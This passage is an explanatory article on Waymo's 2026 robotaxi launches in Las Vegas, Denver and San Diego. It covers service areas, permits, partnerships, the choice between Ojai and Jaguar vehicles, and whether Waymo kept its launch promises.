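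The Las Vegas service runs along the Strip from Boulder Junction in the south to Sahara Avenue in the north, and from the edge of Spring Valley to Winchester, according to Herger. In October it covered 24 square miles, 40% of the size of the Denver service area. With 25 free cars in each area, the nearest would be about half a mile away on average in Las Vegas and 0.8 miles away in Denver.

Sahara Avenue is roughly the southern boundary of the City of Las Vegas, so most of the service area lies outside the city, in Clark County. Mayor Shelley Berkley nevertheless welcomed Waymo. The Las Vegas Review-Journal quoted her statement calling it "not a science experiment" but a proven and safe alternative.

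Nevada, like California, requires separate permission to operate driverless cars and to carry passengers in them. Its Department of Motor Vehicles oversees driverless testing, and the Nevada Transportation Authority licenses companies that carry passengers. When Waymo announced its plans in 2025, it still needed clearance for both testing and commercial service, according to Particle.news' *Waymo to Launch Robotaxis in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit*.

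Las Vegas businesses were keen to work with Waymo. In August, Waymo became a partner of the Raiders football team and their home, Allegiant Stadium, which gave Waymo's cars a dedicated pick-up area. It also announced a partnership with the Venetian, a resort on the Strip.

On 21 October, Waymo began serving Harry Reid International Airport from dedicated zones at Terminals 1 and 3. Only riders it had already admitted in Las Vegas could use the service. This probably kept early demand low, since many people who land there are visitors who would not have signed up in advance.

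### Do Denver and San Diego use only Ojais?

Axios reported that Denver and San Diego opened with only Ojais, while Tampa got Jaguars. The evidence for Denver is strong because Prentzel wrote that riders there would use the Ojai, and Chuang had described a test fleet of dozens of the vans.

The evidence for San Diego is weaker. KSL and Aere both published photographs of Ojais in the city in August, but Jaguars could have been operating there too. According to Particle.news, Waymo's plan in 2025 was to use both models in its new cities. Axios is probably right about San Diego, because its account of Denver fits the other evidence, but Waymo could have added Jaguars after the launch.

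Waymo's chief marketing officer, Suzanne Philion, wrote in the company's announcement that the launches in San Diego, Tampa and Colorado brought the "newest vehicle platform" to more riders. If Axios is right about Tampa, that cannot be true of all three places.

In Las Vegas, most of the cars are Ojais. Herger called the fleet the first to consist "primarily" of them, so it may include a few Jaguars. The Las Vegas fleet was probably not the first, since Denver had opened with Ojais 13 days earlier. Waymo also chose Las Vegas as one of the first three cities for the silver version.

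### Why start a new city with the new car?

Waymo has hundreds of Ojais in stock, but any Jaguar it sends to a new city must come from an existing service or from the last cars awaiting conversion.

Starting with the Ojai also avoids doing some work twice. If Waymo opened a city with Jaguars and switched later, it would have to test the Ojai there as well, retrain its technicians and stock different spare parts. In San Francisco or Phoenix, it has already done this work for the Jaguar and can keep using the Jaguars until they wear out.

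The older cities also had freeway rides, which the Ojai could not provide in June without a person at the wheel. A new city has no freeway service to lose. In Denver, the Ojai's equipment for clearing snow and ice also helps. But Waymo does not start every new city with the van. It sent Jaguars to Tampa, possibly because the city has no snow and Waymo still had newly converted cars to place, though it did not give a reason.

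The drawback is that Waymo has to learn about a new city and a new car at the same time. In Denver, it can't compare an Ojai with a Jaguar on the same streets, as it can in Los Angeles.

A city with only Ojais could give outsiders a crash rate for the van, which they have lacked so far. Denver's mileage figures would cover the Ojai alone. At 1,000 miles per van per week, 50 vans would need 40 weeks to drive the 2 million miles that could show whether the Ojai has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo would first have to add Denver to its safety analysis.

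### Promise and outcome

| | Denver | Las Vegas | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised launch | 2026 | Summer 2026 | 2026 |
| First public riders | 1 September | 14 September | 1 September |
| Open to everyone | Not by late November | Not by late November | 14 October |
| Service area | 60 square miles | 24 square miles | Extended to La Jolla |
| Cars | Ojais | Mostly Ojais | Probably only Ojais |

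Waymo met the launch date in all three cities, although it launched in Las Vegas with only about a week of summer left. It had not promised a date for opening the service to everyone. San Diego's service opened to everyone after six weeks. Denver's still had not by late November, 12 weeks after launch, and the city's first real snowstorm was still to come.
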